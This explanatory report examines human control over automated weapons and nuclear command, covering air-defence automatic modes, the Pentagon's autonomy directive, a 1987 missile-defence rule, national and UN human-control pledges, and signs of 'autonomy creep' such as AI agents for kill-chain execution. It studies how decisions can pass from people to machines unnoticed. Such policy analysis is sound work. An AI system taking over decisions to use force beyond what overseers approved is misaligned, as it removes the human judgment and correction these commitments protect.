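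In Ukraine, the pressure to automate varies with the speed of the incoming weapon. A Russian attack drone flying at 50 metres a second takes about 17 minutes to cover its last 50 km. A cruise missile at 250 metres a second takes a little over three minutes, and a ballistic missile at 2 km a second takes 25 seconds. Crews can decide about drones one by one, and Ukrainian teams shoot many down with machine guns or small interceptor drones piloted by people.

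Cost gives the crews another reason to keep the decision to fire. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, while the drones cost some tens of thousands of dollars each. If Russia sent 500 drones in a single night, firing two interceptors at each would cost $4 billion. Automatic mode makes sense for the few ballistic missiles in such a raid, but a person has to judge which of the other targets are worth a scarce interceptor.

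The first Ukrainian Patriot crews trained in the United States for about ten weeks, much less than American crews usually do, and in May 2023 shot down a Kinzhal, a Russian air-launched ballistic missile. Their success is weak evidence against Hawley's view, because the Ukrainians chosen were already experienced air defenders and had learned elsewhere much of what he thought supervisors needed to know.

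### Why people accepted automatic fire here

The time available for a nuclear launch decision can also be short, so time pressure alone does not explain why navies and armies accepted automatic fire and presidents did not. Three features of air defence make it easier to give up human approval.

Phalanx fires only at objects that are close, fast and heading for the ship, and few harmless things behave like that. The gun also has a short range, and the crew can switch it off when the threat passes. An officer can therefore predict with some confidence what it will shoot at. No one can specify as precisely when a nuclear strike is justified, because that depends on who attacked, why, and what the leader hopes will happen next.

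A mistake also does less harm, because a defensive missile that hits the wrong aircraft does not bring a second country's arsenal into the war within half an hour. The Patriot shootings killed three people, but the war went on as before and the Army could change its procedures. The harm can still be serious, as with Flight 655, where 290 people died and Iran believed that the Americans had done it on purpose.

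Finally, a crew often has no good alternative to automatic mode. A frigate gains nothing by waiting for the missile to land, whereas a state with submarines can absorb a nuclear attack and answer it the next day. A ship can still use decoys, leave the area or stay farther from shore, and a radar aircraft can look over the horizon. Detecting a cruise missile 150 km away instead of 20 km gives the crew more than eight minutes instead of one. Navies have bought such aircraft, but automatic mode remains the fallback for missiles that get through or appear late.

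### The exemption in the Pentagon's rules

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, treats this kind of defence as a special case. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require anyone to approve each shot. *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) explains that the directive's strictest safeguard is that senior leaders must review an autonomous weapon before development begins. An autonomous weapon is one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". By that definition, Phalanx in automatic mode is autonomous, and so is Patriot.

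The directive exempts both from the senior review. The exemption covers weapons that an operator supervises and can stop, when they defend a crewed base, ship or vehicle against attacks too fast ("time-critical") or too numerous ("saturation") for someone to approve each shot. The 2023 revision extended it to the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. These systems may not select people as targets, and they must still pass tests and have trained operators.

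The exemption fairly closely follows the features that made automatic fire tolerable. It covers only material targets, local defence and attacks that leave no time for approval. Its weakness is that a weapon counts as "supervised" if the operator is able to intervene. The Tornado's destruction shows that a crew can have the means to stop a shot, and a minute to do it, without seeing any reason to. The directive would protect judgment better if it required evidence that crews stop wrong engagements in exercises.

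For weapons outside the exemption, the Pentagon's leaders can waive the review when the military need is urgent. Section 1061 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 now requires the Pentagon to report these waivers to the defence committees of Congress, with a description of the weapon, the reason and the expected duration. Toh calls this a small but critical step and notes that it doesn't limit the waivers. The requirement also doesn't cover weapons that need no waiver, so if officials decided that a new weapon counted as supervised local defence, Congress would not learn of it from these reports.

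The directive's definitions therefore matter a good deal, and in 2026 they were publicly disputed. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued in July that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons had exposed disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means, and that the definitions should be updated rather than replaced.

There is a reasonable case both for changing the present definition and for keeping it. It depends on whether an operator intervenes after the machine selects a target, so it excludes a weapon that waits for a hurried approval, even if the software chose the target and the operator could not check the choice. A new definition could take account of how much the operator knows. But engineers can apply the existing test to a design, while officials could argue endlessly about how much an operator understood. An update could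 keep the test and narrow or clarify the exemption, for instance by stating how large an area "local" defence may cover.

### A rule from 1987

Congress once went further than the directive. Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative was a plan to shoot down Soviet missiles, partly with weapons in orbit. Section 224 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1988 and 1989* (1987) forbade any federal agency to plan for, fund or otherwise support command systems that would let such defences start firing "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority".

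The rule applies from the planning stage and has no waiver or end date. Its most important word is "affirmative", which rules out a system that fires unless somebody objects. The rule covers only defence against strategic ballistic missiles in the boost phase, while the rocket engines burn, and in the post-boost phase, when the last stage releases its warheads. It does not mention space, but at the time only weapons in orbit had much prospect of reaching Soviet missiles so early. Defences that strike warheads later in flight are outside the rule, as are Patriot and Phalanx.

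Congress did not define the "appropriate" level of authority, and it required a human decision only to "initiate" fire. A commander could therefore start the battle once and leave thousands of separate shots to computers. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989) recommended much the same arrangement, with people deciding when to begin the battle. It also favoured Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for thousands of small orbiting interceptors with "essentially complete autonomy". Spreading the software across many independent computers was meant to answer critics who doubted that one enormous program would work in its first real battle. An earlier Pentagon-sponsored study had estimated that a defence with no coordination between its weapons would need only about 20 per cent more weapons.

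According to the paper, a defence has four or five minutes to destroy a missile during its boost phase, and some experts had concluded that a computer would have to open fire. If satellites detect the launch after one minute, as in Blair's timeline, and the nearest interceptor needs 100 seconds to cover 500 km, 80 to 140 seconds remain for everything else, including any human decision.

| Boost phase | Left for tracking, deciding and sending the order |
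|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 140 seconds |
| 4 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 3 minutes, as for a modern solid-fuel missile | 20 seconds |

An officer on duty could just about have made the decision in time against the slower missiles of the 1980s, but a president could not. Against a modern missile, tracking would probably take up the 20 seconds. Commanders could comply with Section 224 only by deciding before the launch, for example by activating the system in a crisis, or by waiting until the post-boost phase to intercept. The text leaves open whether activating the system in advance counts as an affirmative decision to fire. If it does, commanders could activate the system and let it fire without further approval, as a ship's captain can with Phalanx.

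The Heritage paper reports another worry of the time, that a computer error could start the battle, much like an accidental missile launch. The paper's own testing plan gives some ground for that worry, because it proposed simulated attacks that the computers could not distinguish from real ones. In 1979, simulated attack data had entered NORAD's live display, and an autonomous defence connected to that display might have opened fire.

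### Did the rule survive?

In December 2024 Congress gathered scattered missile-defence provisions into a new chapter of the US Code, the official compilation of federal statutes. The Code now marks many of the old provisions as repealed and gives the number of the section that replaced each one, but it does neither for Section 224. The new chapter, *Title 10, Chapter 551*, has 18 sections on matters such as budgets, testing and hypersonic weapons, and none has a title that suggests a rule about human decisions.

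The 2010 edition of the US Code reproduced the full wording of Section 224 in a note. The 2024 edition replaces it with a summary in the notes to a section on weapons procurement schedules. The summary uses the past tense, stating that Section 224 "prohibited" such systems, and omits the ban on planning.

Section 224 appears to be still in force, because the editors who compile these notes cannot repeal an act of Congress. They probably considered it obsolete, since the neighbouring notes summarise other SDI provisions in the same way, including a requirement for reports due in 1988 and 1989. The wording suggests that the rule outlasted SDI, because it refers to "strategic defense" against ballistic missiles in general and sets no time limit, though a government lawyer could argue that the rule ended with SDI, which is named in its heading. No court seems likely to settle the matter soon,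 and an official who reads only the new chapter would not learn that the rule exists.

### Golden Dome

The question has become practical because the United States is again planning to destroy missiles in their boost phase. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on the defence now called Golden Dome, which is to include interceptors in orbit. Until December 2025, the policy set in American law was to rely on nuclear deterrence against larger and more sophisticated missile attacks from powers such as Russia and China. Congress then replaced that with a policy of deploying a "next-generation missile defense shield" against foreign attack, according to the US Code's *National Missile Defense Policy*. The case for automatic firing is much stronger for a defence meant to face hundreds of missiles at once than for one meant to face a few from North Korea.

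The directive's exemption, as worded, would not cover Golden Dome, because shielding a continent is not local defence of a base or ship. Its autonomous interceptors would therefore need the senior review or a waiver, and Congress would have to be told of any waiver.

Congress has considered human control of Golden Dome, though less directly than in 1987. The *GOLDEN DOME Act of 2025* (2025), a Senate bill, asked for a strategy that would "designate a clear human chain of command". This would establish who is responsible for the system, but the people in that chain could still switch it to automatic.

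Section 1654 of the fiscal 2026 defence act became law as the US Code's *Prohibition on privatized or subscription-based missile defense intercept capabilities*. It requires the armed forces to own and operate any defence that physically strikes missiles, and bars them from paying for interceptions by subscription. Toh reads this as a rebuff to SpaceX and other companies that had offered to own the system and license it to the Pentagon. The section also makes the decision to engage, including targeting and launch authorisation, an "inherently governmental function" that only federal officers, employees and service members may perform.

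| Rule | Defences covered | What a person must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 224, 1987 | Against strategic missiles in the boost or post-boost phase | Make an affirmative decision before firing starts | No repeal recorded |
| Directive 3000.09, revised 2023 | All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Exercise appropriate judgment, or supervise in local defence | Pentagon policy, open to revision and waiver |
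| Senate bill, 2025 | Golden Dome | Belong to a clear chain of command | Introduced, not enacted |
| Section 1654, fiscal 2026 | All that physically strike missiles | Decide to engage, as a federal official or service member | In force |

Section 1654 covers the most missile defences. Its purpose was to keep contractors from making the decision to fire, and it is more naturally read as treating a soldier who switches on an automatic mode as having made that decision. On that reading, it does little to stop a machine from firing automatically. The section could also be read as a ban on automatic fire, since a computer is not an officer or an employee, but that would outlaw Patriot's automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and nothing suggests that Congress meant to do so. Section 224 is the only one of these rules that clearly requires a person's approval.

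The case for leaving Golden Dome's first shot to a computer is also weaker than the case for Phalanx. Golden Dome's targets are harder to identify, because a rocket carrying a satellite looks much like a missile while its engines burn. The system would have to ignore every Russian and Chinese space launch, and shooting down one of those rockets over Russia or China would be an attack on a nuclear power. If the system holds fire, the United States can still try to destroy the warheads later in flight, and it can retaliate from its submarines if that fails.

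Commanders could keep the orbital interceptors inactive in peacetime and let them fire only after a person judged an attack likely. This would satisfy the looser reading of Section 224 and avoid most accidents with satellite launches. But it would leave the interceptors useless against a surprise attack, much as the Phalanx on the Stark was on standby.

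## What present commitments to human control cover

In 1987 Congress required an "affirmative human decision" before certain missile defences could fire. Governments have worded their promises about nuclear weapons more loosely. Most are statements by leaders or officials that no court could enforce, and several cover only one step of the process.

A human-control commitment is a law, policy or public pledge that a person will make a specified military decision. In a nuclear alert, people or machines have to report a launch, judge whether it is an attack, choose which options to give the leader, and decide whether to fire. To test how much a commitment protects, suppose that software has judged an attack to be real and picked one response, and that the president has one minute to accept or refuse it. An adviser speaking at an ordinary pace could say about 150 words on the attack and the recommended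 strike in that time, which would leave no time for questions.

### The American, British and French formula

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, recommended that the United States declare that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It also wanted Russia and China to make the same promise. The Biden administration went further in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France used nearly the same words in a joint paper for that year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

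"Informing" is the most important word in the formula because it extends the promise beyond the launch to the earlier assessment of the attack, and probably to the list of options. But the governments did not define which actions are "critical". Computers already issue the first missile alert without anyone's approval, so some automatic steps evidently fall outside the promise. If software ranked ten possible strikes and showed the president only the first, then on a strict reading, removing the other nine would be a critical action that an officer had to approve. The officer could approve it in ten seconds, however, without breaking the promise. The formula requires people at each critical step but does not guarantee them a minimum amount of time or alternatives to consider.

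The same wording also places different demands on the three governments. Britain and France have no land-based missiles, and their submarines can launch later, so their leaders would seldom have to decide within a minute. An American president might have to, because the United States has 400 missiles in silos.

None of this binds a later government. The 2022 review was a policy document, which another administration can replace without a vote. The State Department put the formula in a declaration on military AI that it published in February 2023 for other countries to support, but the version they endorsed that November did not include it.

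Congress made a narrower commitment in Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, which states that it is American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include the checks on whether an order is genuine and the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. They protect the role of launch crews, who act after the president has decided. The section does not mention warning, assessment or the choice of options. It is also a statement of policy that uses "should" instead of "shall" and carries no penalty.

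In 2023, Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others introduced a bill that would have had more force, but Congress did not pass it. The bill would have denied federal money to any autonomous weapon that could launch a nuclear weapon, or select targets for one, without meaningful human control. Officials can face penalties for spending money in violation of a law, so a funding ban has some effect even in secret programmes.

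### What China and Russia have said

In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly asked China and Russia to match the American, British and French promise. China did so in part on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Each government reported this in its own account of the meeting, but neither signed anything.

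Their sentence covers only the final decision, so China remains free to automate the warning, the assessment and the preparation of options. It also does not conflict with the early warning counterstrike that the Pentagon thinks China is preparing. A Chinese leader who had ten minutes, or only one, to approve a launch after a satellite alert would still be keeping the promise.

Russia's published doctrine, which Vladimir Putin last revised in November 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president, but this rule does not mention AI. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on AI in nuclear command, cites promises of human control by the United States, China, Britain and France, but none by Russia. It urges other states to make similar promises.

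Perimeter shows why the difference matters. If a Russian president switched it on in a crisis and then died, officials could say the president had made the decision, as the doctrine requires, even if software gave the launch order hours later. The statement by Biden and Xi has the same gap, because neither leader said when the person must decide. Section 224 at least tied the human decision to the start of firing.

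### Who voted against human control

In its resolution of 1 December 2025, the Assembly demanded human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to report voluntarily to international forums on how they carry out those policies. The resolution's preamble includes a warning that AI could shorten the time for action and response, which is absent from the national promises.

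The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026). The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. The Assembly's resolutions on such matters are recommendations, so even the states that voted in favour accepted no legal duty.

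Britain and France opposed the nuclear resolution even though it quotes their own promise of human control. They may have objected to its breadth, since it covers whole command systems and they had promised human control only over actions critical to a decision. They may also have disliked the request to explain their procedures to other countries. Their objection was probably specific to the nuclear text, because neither voted against a companion resolution on military AI in general, which passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations.

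The United States opposed both UN resolutions, the broader one on military AI and the one on nuclear weapons. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation's fear that the broader resolution would lead to "centralized control over a critical technology", and the association considers the vote on the nuclear resolution consistent with that outlook. A vote against the nuclear resolution is therefore weak evidence that a government wants machines to launch its weapons, and better evidence that the nuclear powers do not want other states to supervise how they keep their promises.

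*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, describes the resolution as a cautious move towards lower risk, limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear-armed states and other states. That divide remained at the end of 2026. The Assembly had put the subject on the agenda of its next session. In November, Roberto Velasco, the foreign minister of Mexico, which leads the initiative, said that humans must always take part in a decision to use weapons of mass destruction (Luna, *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*, 2026).

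In December the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons held their first review conference. Speakers at a forum beforehand warned that AI could leave leaders less time to defuse a crisis (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). The treaty's 75 parties then called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, and their warning about AI expressly included early-warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference (Daily Sitka Sentinel, 2026, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*).

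### One minute and one option

| Commitment | Does it bind? | Steps it names | Met with one minute and one option? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | No, a later administration can replace it | Informing the president, carrying out the decision | Yes, if people approved the assessment and the option |
| American, British and French paper, 2022 | No | The same | Yes, on the same condition |
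| US defence act for fiscal 2025, Section 1638 | A statement of policy in law, without a penalty | Checking and carrying out orders | Yes |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | No | The decision to use | Yes |
| Russian doctrine, 2024 | Binds officials, but the president can change it | The decision to use | Yes |
| UN resolution, 2025 | No | The whole command system | Arguable, since "control and oversight" has no definition |

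To promise a leader more time, a government would have to stop planning to launch silo missiles before incoming warheads land. It could much more easily promise that the leader will always be offered at least two choices, including waiting, and will be told separately what each kind of sensor has detected. A president with one minute to decide would then have a real choice if told, for example, that satellites had detected an attack, radars had not, and submarines could still retaliate the next day.

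Present commitments also rarely cover predelegation, in which a leader gives subordinates advance permission to retaliate. A president could pass the decision to a general or a duty officer in a bunker without breaking a pledge of human control, because either one is a person. The American formula refers to the president's own decisions, but it does not rule out the president making one in advance.

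### A first step, or too narrow

In 2024, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued that China should promise human control. China has since made such a promise, which they call "a valuable first step" in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026). They describe progress among the nuclear powers as modest and say much work remains. They also report that the Pentagon is not prioritizing AI in nuclear operations. It has used AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command, but has concentrated its use of AI on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

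On that account, the governments give up little by making a pledge now, and it may matter later. An official who proposed an automatic launcher would have to contradict the president's public commitment. A state that has promised human control would also find it awkward to threaten an enemy with automatic retaliation, because such a threat works only if the enemy believes it. The pledge does less to reduce fear of a rival, because an American planner who already suspects China of automating has no way to check.

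Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, thinks control over the launch is not enough. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), the text of a July speech in Italy, Kimball argues that the speed of AI may endanger human oversight of nuclear plans as well as of the main decisions. The option a president sees in a crisis comes from a plan that staff wrote months or years before. If software chose the plan's targets, a president could approve them without anyone having examined the choice. Kimball also quotes the 2021 commission's forecast that AI would automate "some of the intermediate stages" between detecting a target and striking it. The statement by Biden and Xi does not cover those stages.

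The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, shares Shanahan's concern that AI can shape a leader's view of a crisis through tools outside the nuclear chain, such as intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support tools. Isabelle Williams, a senior director there, doubts that human control means much if AI has shortened decision time so much that people are "compelled to rely on AI to keep up".

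Scharre and Depp's account of the Pentagon's priorities does not answer Williams's concern, and to some extent supports it. They say the Pentagon is adopting AI for planning and intelligence analysis, the uses that worry Williams most. Before the first satellite alert, the president would already have in mind AI analysts' descriptions of an adversary's preparations.

A broader pledge would also have drawbacks. A pledge of human control over all warning would be false from the day a government made it, because automatic alerts have existed for decades, and governments that had broken one part of a pledge would take the rest less seriously. The narrow pledge is clear, and two rivals have agreed to it. Specific additions would be more useful, such as a named officer who confirms that an attack is real and a second option for the leader. These would not require anyone to define "meaningful" control.

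### Testing the promise with fail-safe reviews

A government can also check whether its system would meet its commitment to human control. The Nuclear Threat Initiative proposes comprehensive, independent and periodic fail-safe reviews to make nuclear and related systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The US Congress ordered one, the Failsafe Review, in 2021. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, led an earlier review for the Pentagon in the early 1990s. In the following years, the Navy added a control to its missile submarines that prevented crews from launching without a code from outside.

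Adding a safeguard can create another risk. The control that makes a rogue launch by a submarine crew much harder also leaves the submarine more dependent on a link to headquarters, which an enemy might cut. Reviewers therefore have to weigh accidental launches against failed retaliation, and a review of accidents alone would be incomplete.

Past reviewers could assume that systems would behave as designed, that human judgment remained central to decisions, and that engineers could adequately test a technology before it entered service. Williams thinks AI undermines all three assumptions. AI also interacts across many systems at once instead of arriving as a separate piece of hardware. Williams adds that few of the engineers building the most advanced models know how nuclear forces operate, and that many of the officers and officials responsible for those forces know little about the models.

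A serious review of this would need both groups, with access to secret procedures. They could first trace everything on the leader's screen to its source, including intelligence from outside the nuclear chain. They could then run the whole procedure under time pressure with false data, such as the simulated attack that reached NORAD's displays in 1979. They would record who questioned the warning, how many options reached the person playing the president, and how long that person had to choose. If that person always received one option and one minute, the system would still comply with nearly every commitment in the table, but the reviewers could report it as unsafe.

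Such exercises can find faults but cannot prove that none remain. If people caught the false warning in all 20 exercises, then by the rule of thumb for error rates, reviewers could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that people would miss fewer than about 15 per cent of such warnings. Participants who know that reviewers are testing them will also be more suspicious than officers on an ordinary night.

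The timing of the reviews also matters. If contractors updated the software every month and reviewers reviewed it every five years, 59 of every 60 versions would enter service without a review. The armed forces would need a smaller test for each update and a rule that keeps the old version in use until the new one passes.

Even a thorough review would not reassure a rival, who could not check it. Governments could still publish how often they hold reviews, whether outsiders take part, and the minimum time and number of options they give a leader in exercises. Strategic Command, which describes AI as integral to its work, could report the minimum time and number of options without revealing any targets.

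## Signs that decisions are passing from people to machines

Autonomy creep is the transfer of a decision from people to machines one part at a time, without any explicit choice to remove the person. It can happen even while a government keeps its promise of human control to the letter.

Useful automation takes over work but leaves the same person to decide. For example, a Ukrainian drone pilot may choose a tank on the screen and let software steer the last few hundred metres after jamming cuts the radio link. Open delegation hands over the decision, but someone with authority chooses to do so, as when a captain switches Phalanx to automatic. That choice may be secret, as Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders were, and it may be unwise, but a successor can find it and reverse it. Under autonomy creep, by contrast, nobody ever compares what the armed force gains with what it loses.

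SIPRI (2020), in joint work with the International Committee of the Red Cross, pointed out that autonomy in weapons changes how people make decisions about force, even where people still make them. Almost any automation therefore affects a decision a little, and it is hard to tell when the automation has taken over the decision.

### Software that ranks options

If software ranks forty possible strikes and a commander picks one, the commander formally makes the decision. An armed service could test whether this is true in practice by giving two similar groups of commanders the same crisis and reversing the list for one group. If 90 per cent choose a certain strike when it is listed first and 85 per cent choose it when it is listed last, the commanders are judging the strikes. If the share falls from 90 to 30 per cent, the order of the list is determining about 60 per cent of the choices,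 and whoever wrote the scoring rule has more influence than the commander.

Ranking software that passes this test is useful automation, but it can later fail the test without anyone intending that. The first version might show all forty options with reasons and give the commander twenty minutes. Commanders complain about clutter, so the next version shows five. A later one shows only the best, with the others behind a button. Exercise planners then notice that approval has become the slowest step and cut it to one minute. Finally, an engineer worried about lost connections adds a countdown that sends the order if the commander does not reply. Each change addresses a real concern, and nobody proposes that software should choose the strikes. The decision has probably passed to the software by the time the commander sees one option for one minute, and the countdown then formally removes the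 human decision point.

Such changes are not necessarily a loss. A commander who limits a weapon in advance to a certain area, period and kind of target may control the result better than an operator who approves each shot in five seconds. This is the main justification for automatic air defence. But advance limits work only if the commander knows they will replace later approval and sets them tightly enough. Under autonomy creep, the limits were usually set when everyone expected a person to check each case.

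*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a law article by a US major, argues that the Pentagon should keep meaningful human control over its AI, including language models. Such a standard can cover the ranking case because it normally requires the person to make an informed choice, not merely to be present.

### Signs in the design

One sign is a specification that may require a response faster than any person could give. Contract notices, test reports and budget documents sometimes state such times. In 2020 the US Army reported that an exercise called Project Convergence had cut the time between detecting a target and firing at it from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. If the software and radio links used 12 of those seconds, a soldier would have 8, one more than ARI thinks people need for a full picture of the situation. But a short total time does not prove that no person is involved. Soldiers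 still approved the shots in that exercise, and in other cases timing starts only after someone has approved the target.

Operating manuals and screen designs can show whether a system acts by default when its operator does not respond. A paper from the NATO-affiliated Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC) uses "management by consent" for systems in which a person must approve each action, and "management by exception" for those in which a person can only veto. Many systems offer both modes, so the existence of an automatic mode does not show that crews use it. The default action also matters, since a drone that flies home when it loses contact is safer for doing so.

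The JAPCC paper on hypersonic weapons considers how a command system might go from having a person in the loop, to on the loop, to out of it. A person must be in the loop during testing, training and early use. A cautious period on the loop may follow as a step towards removing the person. The paper favours requiring an operator's consent over letting the system act unless an operator intervenes, because operators who only watch become complacent, except when almost no time is left.

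The JAPCC paper is not itself an example of autonomy creep, because it proposes the change openly. It also warns that "brittle" automation can break suddenly and cause one failure after another. It illustrates its remedy, graceful degradation, with an uncrewed boat whose software increases engine power to make up for a strong current or a propeller fouled by seaweed. The boat should show its operator how hard the engine is working, so the operator can step in before it fails.

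The plan could still let decisions pass gradually from people to machines. Its exception for cases where almost no time is left could become the norm, because defence against hypersonic weapons, the paper's subject, is such a case. The paper also ties each step to the system's stage of development and sets no error rate that the system must reach first, so a programme could move a person from approving actions to watching them just because a phase had ended. Requiring a signed decision, backed by evidence, at each step would prevent this.

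### Signs in the rules

Changes in wording are the easiest signs to find and among the easiest to misread. In CSIS's *PONI Live Debate*, a speaker argued that AI was suitable for nearly all of nuclear command, except for automated release of nuclear weapons "with humans not on the loop". Read literally, this would let a machine launch nuclear weapons as long as someone could veto it. The speaker may not have meant that, and admitted to exaggerating a little for the debate. But if official documents adopted "on the loop" as their usual phrase, their promise of human control would be much weaker.

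Definitions can also hide a shift of decisions to machines, or suggest one that has not happened. Enemark points out in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* that Britain has defined "autonomous" more strictly than the Pentagon, reserving the word for systems that understand "higher-level intent". A British minister could therefore deny that the country had any autonomous weapons while the Royal Navy's Phalanx guns were operating in automatic mode.

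Widening exemptions show up in revised policies, such as the 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive, and in waiver notices to Congress, though some revisions only clarify what officials already allowed. An exemption can also cover more decisions to fire without any change to its text, for example when an army protects ten times as many bases with automatic guns.

Approval can also move to lower ranks, through delegation memos and rules of engagement that are mostly secret. In early 2025 American commanders reportedly gained more freedom to order strikes outside war zones without asking the White House. Delegation of this kind leaves the decision with a person, and a colonel who has an hour may judge better than a president who has to decide in a minute. It becomes a sign that decisions are passing to machines when the new approvers have too many cases to examine each one, or are too junior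 to question the software.

### Signs in what crews do

Exercises show which habits crews will take into a war. If crews train almost entirely in automatic mode, they will know the manual procedure only from reading about it. Exercise reports and training schedules can show whether this is happening, but some exercises use automatic mode for a good reason, such as testing it.

Shrinking crews matter when each operator has more decisions to make. The load is simple to estimate:

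*share of each hour spent on decisions = machines × decisions per machine per hour × minutes per decision ÷ 60*

An operator with ten drones, each requiring four two-minute decisions an hour, would need 80 minutes of decision time every hour. Cutting each decision to 30 seconds reduces that to 20 minutes. A military service that gives each operator more machines may therefore shorten the review of every target without changing a rule. Staffing tables and job descriptions show the ratio of people to machines, but not the reason for it. A crew may have shrunk because software now steers the vehicle, which leaves the remaining people more time to make decisions.

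A low override rate is informative only when compared with the machine's error rate. If independent checks find that 2 per cent of recommendations are wrong, operators who reject 0.2 per cent catch at most one error in ten. If only 0.1 per cent are wrong, the same operators may be catching every error. Armed forces can count overrides from system logs, but they seldom publish the counts. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Override rates would help to show whether this is already happening.

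The last sign is that people can no longer do the job by hand. The US Navy cut back training in navigation by the stars around 2000, then restored it at the Naval Academy in 2015 because an enemy might jam or hack satellite navigation. Syllabuses and the hours that crews train with their screens off show whether a skill is disappearing. Many lost skills don't matter, but the ones people use to check the machine are worth protecting, such as calling sensor sites, which helped officers reject NORAD's false alarm in 1980.

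### The Pentagon's 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. In it he tells the armed forces that "speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". According to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), it is the third such strategy in four years, so the wish for speed is not new. Several of the strategy's orders, however, relate directly to the signs above.

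Hegseth's memo requires measures of "operational cycle time" for seven leading projects, with monthly reports to senior officials. One of them, Agent Network, will develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the steps from finding a target to striking it). Measuring cycle time does not set a limit that people cannot meet, but officials who report the number every month will want it to fall, which adds to the pressure on human approval. The memo lists no measure of how many errors people catch.

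Under the order, exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous systems face a funding review. This clearly encourages training with these systems, and it could displace exercises in which crews practise without them. An exercise could still comply by using AI and then switching it off halfway through, which would be good training.

A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute, and Hegseth lists testing and certification among the "blockers". Directive 3000.09, which requires appropriate human judgment over force, is Pentagon policy rather than statute, so the board appears able to waive it. The board cannot waive Section 224, the 1987 rule on missile defence. It is unclear whether Congress would be told of a waiver granted by the board, as it now must be when the directive's senior review is waived.

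Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. Crews that had learned where one model fails would have to learn this again for the next, perhaps several times a year, and might stop looking for weak points.

The memo does not mention human approval of force, but that proves little, because the directive still applies and a short document about adopting AI need not repeat it. The memo also contains a more worrying instruction, to redesign existing procedures as if today's AI had existed when people first wrote them. A designer who starts from scratch can leave out an approval step without anyone recording a decision to remove the person.

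In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, published by the National Defense University, Annett and Giordano describe the Pentagon's initiative as "a reconfiguration of decision-making authority". The orders could lead to that, but they work by changing incentives, and it is too early to say how crews have responded.

### Budgets and a new command

The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2026 listed autonomy as a separate category for the first time, at $13.4 billion, including about $9.4 billion for uncrewed aircraft. Much of this money buys drones that people fly by remote control, so the total is a poor measure of whether people or machines decide to fire. Spending on the people who check the machines is a better indicator, and in May 2025 Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational testing of weapons to about half its size.

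The Pentagon is also reorganising around uncrewed and autonomous systems. In July 2026, Hegseth created a portfolio manager for uncrewed systems who reports directly to the department's top leadership (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the services' drone operations (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command should start work late in 2027 and will promote autonomous and robotic systems across all the services (Trevithick 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). Each service will have its own component (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

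*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that gives the command's mission as building and sustaining cheap uncrewed forces quickly "while winning the cost exchange". The memo sets 4 December as the date for instructing the services on careers in robotics, 7 January for nominating a commander, and 1 October 2027 for initial operations.

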